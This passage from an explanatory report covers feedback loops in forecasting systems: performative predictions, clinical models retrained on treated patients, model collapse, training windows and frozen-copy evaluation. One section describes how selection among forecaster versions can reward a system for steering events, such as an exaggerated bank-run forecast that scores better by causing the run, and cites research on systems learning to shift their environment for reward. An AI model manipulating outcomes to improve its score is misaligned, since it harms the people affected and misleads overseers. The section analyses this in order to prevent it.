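Hardt also gives a way to measure the influence from three successive forecasts, which in the bank's case are 20%, 30% and 35%. The second change divided by the first is 5/10, so β is 0.5, and s, the default rate at a forecast of zero, is 30% − 0.5 × 20% = 20%. An operator could thus learn s without ever forecasting zero. With 1,000 outcomes per round, however, the standard error of β would be about 0.21. The method also works only if nothing else changes. If a recession adds 3 points to the default rate in the second round, the same calculation gives a β of 0.8.

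### Patrols that create their own evidence

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a force that patrols one of two areas each day, chosen at random with probability proportional to the crimes on record for each. A crime enters the records only if the patrol is there to find it. The forecasts in this model affect how much crime gets into the software's data, but not how much crime there is.

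If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11% chance in the other, the force ends up spending all its time in the second area, although a proportionate split would be about 48% to 52%. If the chances are equal, the final split is random, with odds that depend on how many records each area had at the start, so the software does not converge on an even split.

Ensign and colleagues simulated this with estimates of drug use in Oakland. A proportionate split would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the area with the most recorded incidents and the rest to the area with the second most. Over 1,000 simulated days, the first area's share rose towards 100%. Including crimes that residents report reduces this error, because those reports don't depend on where the patrols are. When reported crimes count as much as crimes found by patrols, their formula gives a long-run share of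 about 60%, which is closer but still too high. This assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate, which the researchers doubt.

Their remedy is to discard some of the records. If an area gets 90% of the patrols, the software ignores 90% of the crimes that patrols find there. The simulated shares then moved to the right values, both in the simple model and with PredPol, a commercial policing product. This is a version of weighting each outcome according to its chance of being observed, and it is unusually easy here because the software set the patrol probabilities.

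### Clinical models that retrain on treated patients

Hospitals have the opposite problem when a warning works. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, imagine a risk score that identifies a dangerous drug. Doctors take their patients off the drug, and fewer patients need emergency care. If the hospital fits a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes, the drug looks safer than it is. Doctors who rely on the new score might start prescribing the drug again.

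Liley and colleagues prove that when doctors do more for patients with higher scores, even perfectly fitted scores either settle or end up swinging between two values. They also show that a hospital can get worse results after adopting a better method for fitting the scores. Their simplest solution is to withhold the score for a random group of patients, although those patients lose any benefit from it.

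Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the problem with real hospital records. In one experiment they divided intensive care records into ten periods, trained a model to predict deaths, and retrained it after each period. Whenever the model correctly predicted a death, the simulation had a 5% chance of changing the record to survival, as if the warning had saved the patient.

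After one round of retraining, the model's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who dies than to a random patient who survives, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The retrained model correctly classed 27% of survivors as safe, down from 44%. Retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. Performance roughly stabilised in later rounds.

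This effect seems large for so few prevented deaths, so some of it may have another cause. In the simulation, doctors also neglected patients whom the model rated as safe, which turned 1% of correct predictions of survival into deaths. This could matter a lot because most patients survive. If 10% of patients would die and the model predicts 90% of those deaths, the patients saved are about 0.45% of the total and those who die from neglect are about 0.4%.

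A study of a system in clinical use found a smaller effect. CHARTwatch has warned doctors at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) used surveys and chart reviews of 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often a warning prevented a bad outcome, then simulated retraining. The simulation closest to CHARTwatch assumed that 10% of correct warnings prevented a bad outcome, and in it each retraining reduced the AUC by less than 2%. But the losses add up over successive updates, so a hospital that checked only the latest update might think the problem was negligible.

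Colacci and colleagues suggest removing patients from the data if they had an alert but no bad outcome, since doctors may have saved them. This could preserve the model's ranking, but it's risky for calibration. Suppose 40 of 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without intervention, and doctors save four of them. The recorded rate is then 36%, which is slightly too low. If the hospital removes the 64 flagged patients who stayed well, only the 36 who deteriorated are left, and the rate becomes 100%.

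Harmful mistakes can be even harder to see in the data. Adam and colleagues (2022) describe a case where a model wrongly predicts death, doctors switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies, so the prediction looks correct. Their simulation started with records from 1996–1998 and updated the model every year until 2019. Setting the alarm threshold to maximise a standard accuracy measure produced false alarms for 19% of survivors. A stricter threshold that lowered this to 9% gave a better model on average after 2002, although the model scored slightly lower at the start.

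A small false-alarm rate can do a lot of damage when the event is rare. Adam and colleagues note that if 99% of patients would survive, a 1% false-alarm rate corrupts 0.99% of all records. That nearly doubles the number of recorded deaths, so about half of the deaths in the next model's training data would be false alarms from the previous model.

The usual measures can miss this. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, had already studied what happens when clinicians change their decisions because of an imperfect model. They found that the AUC is misleading in such a loop and that the false-alarm rate detects the problem more reliably. Models updated only on new data were also more vulnerable than models refitted to all the data, probably because older records dilute the corrupted ones.

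### Harmful forecasts that stay accurate

A forecast can do harm and still pass every accuracy check. Suppose half of a hospital's cancer patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With treatment, 80% of the first group and 50% of the second survive. Without treatment, only 20% of the second group would. The hospital has always treated everyone, so its model correctly predicts 80% and 50%. Doctors then decide to stop treating patients whose predicted survival is below 60%.

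| | Before the decision | After the decision and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for slow-growing tumours | 80% | 80% |
| Forecast for fast-growing tumours | 50% | 20% |
| Expected Brier score | 0.205 | 0.160 |
| Patients who survive | 65% | 50% |

The retrained model is perfectly calibrated, separates the groups better and has a better Brier score, but more patients die. Comparing it with a frozen copy doesn't reveal the harm either. The frozen copy still predicts 50% for patients who now survive only 20% of the time, so the retrained model scores much better.

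*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) works out when this can happen. It also shows that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, its use has not changed the outcomes. Unchanged calibration is therefore a sign that a model meant to improve treatment is having no effect.

### Where the influence is close to zero

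A forecast can influence an event only if it reaches someone who acts on it and whose actions can affect the event. Forecasts of the temperature in Dallas, or of last month's inflation figure before its publication, can't influence the outcome because no reader can change it. Fybish and Susnjak also note that feedback loops are less common in weather prediction. Forecasts that a research group keeps in a private database have no influence either, even if they concern something people's actions can affect, such as share prices.

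A forecast probably has little influence on elections, wars and company decisions unless the forecaster has a large audience or its readers include the people who decide. The influence may be strong for a bank run, where depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to, and it is strongest when software acts on forecasts automatically.

A small influence does little harm. When β is 0.02, an event with s = 20% ends up at 20.4%. But the influence can grow as a forecaster becomes better known. Results from its first year, when nobody was reading its forecasts, may be a poor guide to the effects of retraining once investors follow them.

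### When only the evidence changes

A forecaster can affect the evidence it later reads, even if its forecasts don't affect events. For example, it might trade on a prediction market and also use the market's price in its forecasts. Suppose its own research points to 70% and the price is at 50%. It averages the two and forecasts 60%, and its purchases move the price halfway to its forecast, to 55%. The next day it averages 70% and 55%, forecasts 62.5%, and buys again. If other traders don't trade against it, the price is about 69% after ten rounds. The market now appears to support the forecaster's estimate, although no new evidence has arrived and the original price has almost no influence on the forecast. This is most likely in small markets, and an operator can avoid it by saving the price from before the forecaster's first trade and having the forecaster use that price instead.

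A published forecast can return to the forecaster as evidence in the same way. Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds, finds evidence that justifies odds of 3 to 1, and publishes 75%. A news site repeats the number without naming its source. On its next search, the forecaster finds the article, treats it as separate evidence of the same strength, and arrives at 9 to 1, or 90%. People who know how a forecaster works can also change the evidence deliberately. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions customers who change their finances to get a better credit score. A company could similarly publish optimistic press releases for a forecaster to find.

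The model that decides how questions resolve may share the forecaster's blind spots if the two are similar. It may record a false "no" because it finds no report of an event, as with the question about Venezuelan sanctions. A forecaster trained on such answers learns probabilities that are too low but looks calibrated when scored against those answers. Scoring a frozen copy against the same answers would not expose the error.

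A resolving model that can see the forecast may also rely on it when the evidence is unclear. Suppose this happens in 10% of cases. If the model resolves those cases as yes at the forecast rate h, the recorded rate is 0.9p + 0.1h, where p is the true rate. Repeated retraining brings the forecast to p, so the error is temporary. If the model instead always uses the answer with the higher forecast probability, events with a true rate of 60% appear to happen 64% of the time, and events with a true rate of 40% appear to happen 36% of the time. The forecaster then becomes overconfident and stays that way. Hiding the forecast from the resolving model prevents both problems.

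### Learning from its own text

Many forecasters also learn from text they wrote themselves, such as stored lessons, old notes or the reasoning behind successful forecasts. They may face a risk similar to model collapse, the decline of models trained on the output of earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned each generation of a language model on text from the previous one. The quality got worse, and rare content tended to disappear first.

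Chance explains much of this. If something appears in 1% of a model's output, a sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of not containing it at all. A new model trained only on that sample would not learn to produce it, and neither would later models trained on the new model's output. A forecaster could lose a rare but useful reasoning step this way, such as checking whether an event might be postponed.

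Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), prevented the collapse by adding each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing that data. Hardt later analyzed how quickly new real data corrects errors in the first model, assuming unlimited samples to remove the effect of chance. If 10% of each round's training data is real and the rest comes from the latest model, each round removes 10% of the remaining error. After ten rounds, 35% of the original error is left.

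Keeping all the old text slows this down. If the initial data is as large as one round's additions, and each round again adds 10% real and 90% generated text, then 81% of the original error remains after ten rounds, according to Hardt's formula. Keeping old text protects against forgetting but also preserves old mistakes, so a forecaster that keeps every lesson it has written may take a very long time to overcome the bad ones.

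Fresh outcomes serve as the real data in a forecasting loop. A forecaster that becomes overconfident from reading its own articles will be wrong more often, and scoring its forecasts should counteract this. But each outcome is only a yes or no, and the reasoning behind a forecast may run to several pages, so a false claim in a stored note can survive for months if the forecasts that use it happen to be right or if it barely affects the probability. Outcomes also can't restore lines of reasoning that the model no longer tries. And if the forecasts influence events, even fresh outcomes include the forecaster's own effect, which is how the bank's perfect records of real defaults led it to 40%.

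Other models' forecasts can also contaminate a forecaster's training data. In another simulation, Vaid and colleagues used one model to warn of kidney injury and then trained a second model to predict deaths. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. If half of the first model's correct warnings worked, the simulation counted 185 of those deaths as survivals. The second model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but the share of survivors it correctly classed as safe fell from 63% to 54%. The second model's developers might not know that the first model existed.

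### Can training reward a forecaster for steering events?

A forecaster can improve its score by understanding the world or by making the world easier to predict. Suppose depositors run on a bank with probability 0.3 + 0.6h, where h is the probability of a run given in a widely read forecast. The stable, honest forecast is 75%, because publishing it makes the probability of a run 75%. Its expected Brier score is 0.1875. A forecast of 100% exaggerates the risk but gets a much better expected score, 0.10, because it raises the probability of a run to 90%.

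Whether training rewards a forecaster for changing outcomes depends on what the training compares. Ordinary retraining treats past outcomes as given and adjusts the forecast to match them, so it gives no credit for changing them and leads to the stable forecast. Trying several versions of a forecaster and keeping the one with the best live score is dangerous, because each version gets credit for the outcomes it caused and the one that forecasts 100% scores best.

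*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes systems trained in simple simulated environments to maximize only their immediate reward. When an outer process selected among the systems by their performance over time, some still learned to change their environment in ways that increased their later reward. Moving the systems between environments reduced the effect, because a system no longer benefited from the conditions it had created. These were toy problems, but a developer who tries four sets of instructions over four quarters and keeps the one with the best score is running the same kind of selection process.

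Scoring both versions on the same events removes much of the reward for exaggerating. Suppose the operator publishes the 75% forecast for a random half of the banks and the 100% forecast for the other half, then scores both forecasts on every bank. The honest version scores better, averaging 0.150 against 0.175 for the exaggerated one. But if the operator publishes only the exaggerated forecast, the exaggerated version still scores better, at 0.100 against 0.1125. Using the same questions is therefore not enough if only one version can affect the answers.

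Changing the scoring rule is another option. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) proves that when forecasts influence events, the forecast with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes will happen once that forecast is public. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, some scoring rules can make this gap as small as desired. The paper also proves that no such rule exists for questions with three or more possible answers, so a forecaster asked which of five candidates will win could still improve its expected score by favouring the one its forecast helps most.

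## How much weight to give recent outcomes

Even when forecasts don't influence events, old outcomes may reflect conditions that no longer hold. The US Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged at every scheduled meeting from April 2020 to January 2022, raised them at the next ten, and then paused in June 2023. A forecaster that learned only from the meetings with no change would not have expected the first increase, and one that learned only from the ten increases would have been almost certain of an eleventh.

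Each run of meetings belongs to a different regime, a period in which the relationship between evidence and outcomes stays roughly constant. A forecaster that reads the news would have had some warning of both changes. But it still has to learn from past outcomes how much weight to give a speech or an inflation figure.

### How forecasters go stale

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets covering weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. They simulated deployment by training each model on a year of records and measuring its error at a random later date. Accuracy declined as the model aged in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, even though they had excluded datasets with sudden changes. The rate of decline depended heavily on the model. On one dataset, a linear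 model stayed accurate throughout, while a neural network began to fail after about a year.

Language models also do worse on later events. Dai, Teehan and Ren generated 31,510 questions from daily news between 2020 and 2024 for *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024). Without access to news, the models' average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on questions with four options. Retrieving recent articles generally helped but did not stop the decline.

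Ageing probably explains only part of this decline. A model may remember the answers to questions about events in its training data, so some of the decline comes from switching from recall to forecasting. Dai and colleagues also counted refusals as wrong answers, and two models refused so often that they scored below 50%. The later questions may have been harder too, since most models' accuracy fell even when they could read the article containing the answer, though Dai and colleagues attribute that fall to the models' outdated grasp of language.

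The wording of a test can create or remove such a decline. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 mathematics and physics questions from research papers. Eight models scored on average 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their training data ended than on questions from earlier papers. On fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from abstracts, scores mostly fell after that date, presumably because the models had memorized the wording of older papers.

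The closest evidence on trained forecasters comes from Chandak and colleagues, who split their 302 test questions by month. Accuracy and Brier scores gradually worsened from May to August 2025, but the trained models stayed ahead of the untrained versions. The benefit of training therefore seems to have lasted at least four months, although only 47 of the questions were from August.

The scores people use to judge a model also go stale. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested 19 open models on 12 dated datasets, with tasks such as classifying patents and matching legal citations, and then tried to predict each model's next score from its earlier ones. Using only the latest year's score reduced the average error by about a third compared with averaging all past years.

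With monthly scores, the reduction was only about a fifth, and methods that smoothed over several months did even better. A single month's score is noisy, so it helps to average several, even if some are slightly out of date. A forecaster that learns from its outcomes faces the same tradeoff between noisy and outdated data.

### The best window for a wandering rate

A forecaster can estimate the base rate for a type of question by averaging the outcomes of the last n days. Suppose it receives m outcomes a day, each with variance σ², which is p(1 − p) for a yes-or-no event with probability p. Suppose also that the true rate moves up or down at random each day, and that these daily changes have a standard deviation of τ.

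The average of mn outcomes has a variance of σ²/(mn), so a longer window reduces noise. But it also includes older rates. The average misses nearly all of yesterday's movement, half of a movement from the middle of the window, and almost none of one from the start. If a movement happened a fraction x of the window ago, the average misses 1 − x of it. The average of (1 − x)² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so n daily movements add about τ²n/3 to the squared error. The total is

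σ²/(mn) + τ²n/3.

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

n = √(3σ²/(mτ²)).

For a rate near 30%, σ² is 0.21. With 20 outcomes a day and a rate that typically moves half a percentage point a day, the best window is about 35 days.

| Window | Error from noise | Error from old data | Total | Typical error in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.00150 | 0.00006 | 0.00156 | 3.9 points |
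| 35 days | 0.00030 | 0.00029 | 0.00059 | 2.4 points |
| 90 days | 0.00012 | 0.00075 | 0.00087 | 2.9 points |
| 365 days | 0.00003 | 0.00304 | 0.00307 | 5.5 points |

The total is also the amount that the error adds to the expected Brier score. A window of 20 or 60 days would raise it only to about 0.0007, so the operator doesn't need to find the exact optimum, which depends on the unknown τ. Estimating τ takes a long record because, in this example, the true rate typically moves about 1.3 points in a week, while the noise in a weekly average is 3.9 points.

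The best window depends strongly on how many outcomes arrive each day. With 320 a day, roughly what FutureWorld collects, it would be nine days if they all concerned the same rate. With one a day, it would be 159 days. A forecaster that learns about elections from only last month's results therefore uses far too short a window.

Questions that resolve slowly add an error that no choice of window can remove. If the newest outcomes reflect conditions 30 days ago, the rate's movement since then adds 30τ², or 0.00075, to the error. This is more than the entire error of the best window without the delay.

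An operator can also reduce the weight of old outcomes gradually instead of dropping them at a cut-off. The economic forecasting paper *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) explains that when changes are small and frequent, the best weights are close to exponential smoothing, in which each day's weight is a fixed percentage lower than the next day's. In the example, reducing the weight by about 5% a day lowers the total error from roughly 0.0006 to 0.0005.

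### When conditions change suddenly

The calculation is different if the rate jumps overnight from 30% to 45% and stays there. Ten days later, a 35-day window still contains 25 days of outcomes from before the jump and gives an estimate of about 34%. The estimate takes another 25 days to catch up.

Discarding outcomes from before the jump helps only once there are enough new ones. If the operator knows the old rate exactly and keeps using it, the squared error is d², where d is the size of the jump. Estimating the new rate, p, from only N new outcomes gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N. The new outcomes give the better estimate once N exceeds p(1 − p)/d².

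| Jump in the rate | New outcomes needed | Time at 20 outcomes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 45% | 11 | less than a day |
| 30% to 35% | 91 | about 5 days |
| 30% to 31% | 2,139 | about 3.5 months |

The operator can often do better by combining old and new outcomes. Pesaran and Timmermann showed in 2007 that including some data from before a break can help, because the reduction in noise can outweigh the bias. But the best mixture depends on the size of the jump. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* notes that this size is hard to measure soon after a break, even if the break's date is clear, and that no fully satisfactory procedure seems to exist.

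Software can choose a window automatically by comparing estimates from shorter and longer ones. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example in which the shorter window contains 250 observations from after a break and the longer one adds 250 from before it. The longer window's average lies halfway between the old and new averages, so the squared gap between the two windows' estimates is about a quarter of the squared change in the average. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the software uses the shorter window.

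For forecasting questions, a jump from 30% to 40% would produce a gap of 0.0025, compared with about 0.0004 from chance alone, so the change should be easy to spot. A jump from 30% to 35% would produce a gap of only 0.0006, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) reports simulations in which the model was fitted to a recent part of the record, with the length chosen from the data. This reduced forecast error by at least 28% compared with using the full record when conditions changed, and did about as well when conditions were stable. FAR models, which are regressions that summarise many economic series in a few common factors, usually have much longer records than a new forecaster of world events.

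Short windows can also miss part of a cycle. When Vela and colleagues trained a neural network on three months of weather instead of a year, its errors followed the seasons more closely and had higher peaks. A forecaster retrained on a summer's outcomes could make similar seasonal errors about hurricanes, school closures or parliamentary votes.

### Many outcomes, one lesson

The window formula treats every outcome as separate evidence, but one event can settle dozens of questions. Suppose 40 questions about government policy all depend on an election that parties A and B are equally likely to win. Each policy has a 90% chance of happening if A wins and a 10% chance if B wins. Before the election, a forecaster that accounts for both possible winners gives every policy 50%. Another forecaster assumes that A will win and gives every policy 90%.

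| | Brier score at 50% | Brier score at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| B wins | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.41 |

If A wins, the overconfident forecaster leads by 0.16. If the 40 questions were independent, the standard error would be about 0.04, and the lead would look like strong evidence of skill. But all 40 results depended on whether A won, so they amount to a single test, and the forecaster with the worse expected score came out ahead by chance.

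Retraining on these outcomes would reward the same mistake about 40 times. Attempts that assumed A would win score better on roughly 36 of the questions, so training favours them. The model may learn only that A won, which was already available in the news. But it may also learn to pick a winner and treat the result as settled. At the next election, that strategy would again have an expected score of 0.41.

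Paleka and colleagues make this argument with a series of coin flips whose bias depends on a hidden event. Once the event is known, a forecaster that guessed it correctly always has a better expected score than the calibrated one. They say it is unclear whether current language models bet this way, partly because the models' forecasts are not very consistent with each other. Even without a deliberate strategy, if an operator tries several versions and keeps the best, a version that happened to guess the election correctly will probably be the one kept.

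Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, with forecast dates far enough apart that a given election affects only one of them. The best training window is also longer when outcomes come in related groups. If 20 daily outcomes provide only as much information as five independent ones, the best window in the earlier example grows from 35 to 71 days.

### Tests of learning from recent performance

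A cautious way to use recent outcomes is to leave several forecasters unchanged and adjust only their weights in a combined forecast. Ray and colleagues (2023) tested this with the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, to which dozens of research teams submitted weekly forecasts of cases and deaths. They compared ensembles that learned weights from the teams' past performance with an untrained ensemble that took the median of all forecasts. They concluded that the untrained median was a good choice because the teams' relative accuracy kept changing and some forecasts were occasionally far from the data. Trained weights could help when some teams consistently performed well.

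Economists have long found that equal weights often perform as well as fitted ones, because estimating weights adds noise. For example, if two forecasters typically differ by 10 percentage points and the ideal combination gives the better one a weight of 60%, equal weights move the combined forecast 1 point away from the ideal, adding only 0.0001 to the Brier score. Estimating the weight from N outcomes adds about σ²/N. With σ² at 0.21, the fitted weight does better than equal weights only after about 2,100 outcomes, even if the ideal weight never changes. With ten forecasters, there are nine weights to estimate, and the added noise is about nine times as large.

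Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *When Tomorrow Becomes Today*. They built TimEvolve, which combines forecasts of numerical series in eight fields, including energy, traffic and the economy. After each outcome, it keeps the underlying models fixed but updates how much weight it gives each one, how it chooses between candidate forecasts and how closely it follows the chosen forecast.

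On historical data in date order, TimEvolve had 6.3% lower squared error on average than the same system with these settings frozen. The improvement ranged from less than 1% in one field to almost 18% for the economic series.

TimEvolve may avoid some of the problems of fitted weights because it changes its weights cautiously. Where it uses the live record, it weights models in inverse proportion to their typical error, so with two models, one whose errors are 50% larger than the other's still gets 40% of the weight. It also averages over all completed forecasts, not just the latest ones, and gives this record more influence as it grows.

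Much of the gain came from scoring every model after each outcome, including those TimEvolve had not used. When Hu and colleagues let it learn only from the models and candidate forecast it had chosen, it did only slightly better than the frozen system. An operator forecasting public events can easily score several versions too, by saving their forecasts before the answer is known. One election can still shift all the weights in the wrong direction at once, but the operator learns how every version did.

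Google Flu Trends is an earlier example of the risk of fitting a model to a short history. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate flu-related doctor visits from web searches. The developers chose 45 search terms from about 50 million candidates because they matched official figures from earlier years. With so many candidates and so few flu seasons, many terms could match just because they were popular in winter. The developers had to remove some of these by hand, such as searches about high-school basketball.

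Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season. Google refitted the model, but it later overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Lazer and colleagues reported this in 2014 and found that a simple projection from official reports, which were already weeks old, was more accurate. They also pointed out that Google kept changing its search engine, which affected what people searched for. Refitting the model to the pandemic could not account for those changes.

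### Forgetting

Neural networks that train repeatedly on new data can lose earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Vela and colleagues list it among the risks of automatic retraining, which many hospitals have preferred to avoid.

Forgetting happens because the same weights handle many subjects. For example, a forecaster's weather forecasts might be 10 points too high while its election forecasts are right. If it retrains only on weather questions and learns to lower every forecast by 10 points, its weather score improves by 0.01 and its election score worsens by 0.01. A large model can treat the subjects differently and may not make such a crude change, but training would not penalise the change because the data contain no election questions.

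Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than fine-tuning on fixed examples. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in 2025 that it preserved more of a model's earlier abilities for the same performance on a new task. Forgetting depended mainly on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's own attempts, so it tends to find solutions close to what the model already does.

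This is encouraging for a loop like FutureWorld's, which also uses reinforcement learning. But many small updates can add up, so a model that retrains every day for a year could still change a lot.

### What the remedies cost

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes older questions into each round of training. Replay takes computing time and can slow adaptation. In the weather example, with an equal mix of weather and election questions, the crude correction would settle at 5 points, and the weather forecasts would still be 5 points too high. The model may also memorise old answers when it sees the questions again, as Turtel, Franklin and colleagues found with repeated passes.

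How much old material to keep depends on the subject. Thomas and colleagues trained some language models on all available web text up to a given year and others on text from only the previous five years. The models trained on recent text usually predicted the next year's web pages and medical papers better, but they had no clear advantage on scientific preprints. Thomas and colleagues therefore suggest sampling old data less often rather than discarding it.

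Shrinkage pulls a recent estimate towards the long-run rate. If the long-run rate is 30% and 45% of the last 40 outcomes were yes, the operator can treat the long-run rate as worth 60 outcomes:

(40 × 45% + 60 × 30%)/100 = 36%.

If the true rate is still 30%, this reduces the error from 15 points to 6. But if the rate has risen to 45%, the estimate is 9 points too low. Even after 240 outcomes at the new rate, it would be 3 points too low. Shrinkage protects best against short runs of unusual results, but it delays the estimate's adjustment to real changes.

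Mixing several windows avoids having to choose one. With a steady rate and 20 outcomes a day, the average of 7-day, 35-day and 365-day estimates is about as noisy as the 35-day estimate alone. Ten days after a jump from 30% to 45%, the mixture gives 37%, while the 35-day window gives 34%. But after 35 days, the 35-day window gives 45% and the mixture only about 40%, because most outcomes in the 365-day window are from before the jump. The operator could change the mixture's weights as results arrive, but would have to estimate them from the same noisy data.

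Change detection keeps a long window until recent results differ too much from it, then drops the old data. A higher alarm threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more real changes. In the same example, a weekly average has a standard error of about 3.9 points. An alarm set at two standard errors would go off by chance two or three times a year, and each time the forecaster would discard useful data. At three standard errors, false alarms would come about once every seven years, but the alarm would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a real 10-point jump in any given week. An election that settles 40 questions at once could set off either alarm, even if nothing else had changed.

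Recent outcomes can also help an operator choose between these remedies. When Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on all past text with models trained on recent text, the model that did better on the latest year's test also did better the following year in 97% of cases. For web text, a five-year-old test predicted the better model only 51% of the time, although the test's age made little difference for medical papers and preprints. In their tests of the 19 models, the latest monthly score predicted a model's next score better than its historical average did, but it didn't improve the choice of model, because much of the monthly change affected all the models alike.

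## Comparing the retrained forecaster with a frozen copy

After choosing a training method and a window, an operator still has to find out whether they work on questions that nobody can answer yet. Paleka and colleagues describe the gold standard for evaluating any forecaster, which is to run it on open questions and score its forecasts once the questions resolve. If the forecaster retrains itself, the operator also has to run earlier versions of it on the same questions.

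### Running the comparison

Suppose a forecaster retrains at the end of every month, starting in January. Before each update, the operator saves everything that affects its answers, including the weights, stored lessons, probability corrections and instructions. In September, four versions answer the same new questions:

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.200 |
| After the third update | 0.185 |
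| After the sixth update | 0.180 |
| Latest, after the eighth update | 0.190 |

The latest version beats the original by 0.010, so retraining has helped overall. But the version from two updates earlier beats the latest by 0.010, which a comparison with the original alone would not have shown. If that gap is too large to be chance, something went wrong in July or August and the operator should go back to the sixth update.

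All versions should answer at the same hour with the same search tools. If one answers at 9:00 and another at 17:00, the later one could score better just because it saw a court ruling issued at noon. All versions should also get the same number of attempts at each question. If a version's answers to a question have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, averaging seven of them improves its expected Brier score by about 0.009, which is almost as much as the latest version's lead over the original.

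The versions must not have access to each other's forecasts. If the retrained version publishes first, the frozen copy may find its forecast in a search and copy it. Market prices can also hide differences between the versions. Suppose the market price is exactly right and the two versions' own estimates miss it by 10 and 20 points, so their expected scores differ by 0.03. If both average their own estimate with the price, their errors halve and the difference shrinks to 0.0075. An operator can repeat the comparison with market sites blocked, or measure how much each version improves on the crowd's forecast, as Paleka and colleagues propose.

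The operator locks the forecasts before any question can resolve, for instance by sending a dated copy to someone outside the project. The operator also has to set the rule for failed answers by then. If the retrained version times out on the hardest questions, dropping them improves its average score without improving its forecasts. Recording a fallback forecast, such as the base rate, keeps those questions in the comparison.

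Scoring should wait until every question that opened on the same date has passed its deadline, because asking both versions the same questions doesn't remove the bias from early resolution. Suppose the frozen copy gives 30% to each of the one-year questions that have a 30% chance, while the retrained version gives each of them 45%.

| | Frozen copy at 30% | Retrained version at 45% |
|---|---|---|
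| After three months, when every resolved answer is yes | 0.490 | 0.303 |
| After a year, when all the questions have resolved | 0.210 | 0.233 |

An operator who scored the questions after three months would accept an update that had made the forecasts worse.

The comparison also needs extra time for answers that arrive late. In FutureWorld's daily benchmark, Han and colleagues wait two days so that they can score more of the questions.

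### Judging only forecasts made in advance

Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, called this way of judging forecasts the prequential approach, from "predictive" and "sequential". Under its central principle, which Dawid and Vovk state in *Prequential probability* (1999), a test of a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts it issued and on what happened, not on how it made those forecasts or what it would have said in other circumstances.

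When a system keeps changing, its forecasts for March's questions should come from the version that was running in March. Running September's version on those questions is a different test, and usually gives a better score. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains how to choose between methods using the first kind of test. Each method predicts every outcome once, using only earlier outcomes, and the method with the smallest total error is chosen.

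Two results are therefore worth reporting for a self-retraining forecaster. To see whether retraining has helped so far, the operator can add up the scores each version earned while it was live and compare the total with the original's. To decide whether to keep the latest version, the operator can check its score on new questions. In the September example, the first result could look excellent even though the last two updates made the forecaster worse.

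Cross-validation, the usual test in machine learning, doesn't preserve this order. It splits the data into parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the remaining part, and repeats this until each part has been used as the test. The tutorial *Prequential Analysis* points out that two observations can then each be used to forecast the other. If one question asks who will win a party's primary and another asks who will win the presidency, the model can use the result of the presidential election to forecast the primary, which a live forecaster can never do.

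In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls the principle "rather vague" and more of a meta-principle, and it doesn't tell an operator which questions to ask. But Dawid and Vovk give a useful rule for breaking down the results. An operator can check calibration on any subset of questions, as long as they choose each question using only information from before its outcome. That allows a subset like "questions about central banks" but rules out "questions with surprising answers", because a forecaster that correctly gives many events a 20% chance will look badly calibrated on the one in five that happen.

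### What to hold out

Even with new questions, the retrained version may have an unfair advantage if its training data cover the same events as the test, so the operator should hold out whole events rather than single questions. In the earlier example, 40 policy questions depended on one election. Suppose party A wins, 30 of the questions resolve and the forecaster trains on them. It learns that A won and gives each of the other ten policies a 90% chance. A frozen copy without that information stays at 50%, so the retrained version leads by 0.16 without having become better at forecasting.

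To prevent this, the operator assigns each event, along with every question that depends on it, to either training or testing. The operator can't rely on similar wording to find these questions, because a question about a carbon tax and one about school funding can depend on the same election. Han and colleagues' software groups questions by the similarity of their text and keeps one from each group, which removes near-duplicates but can miss pairs like this.

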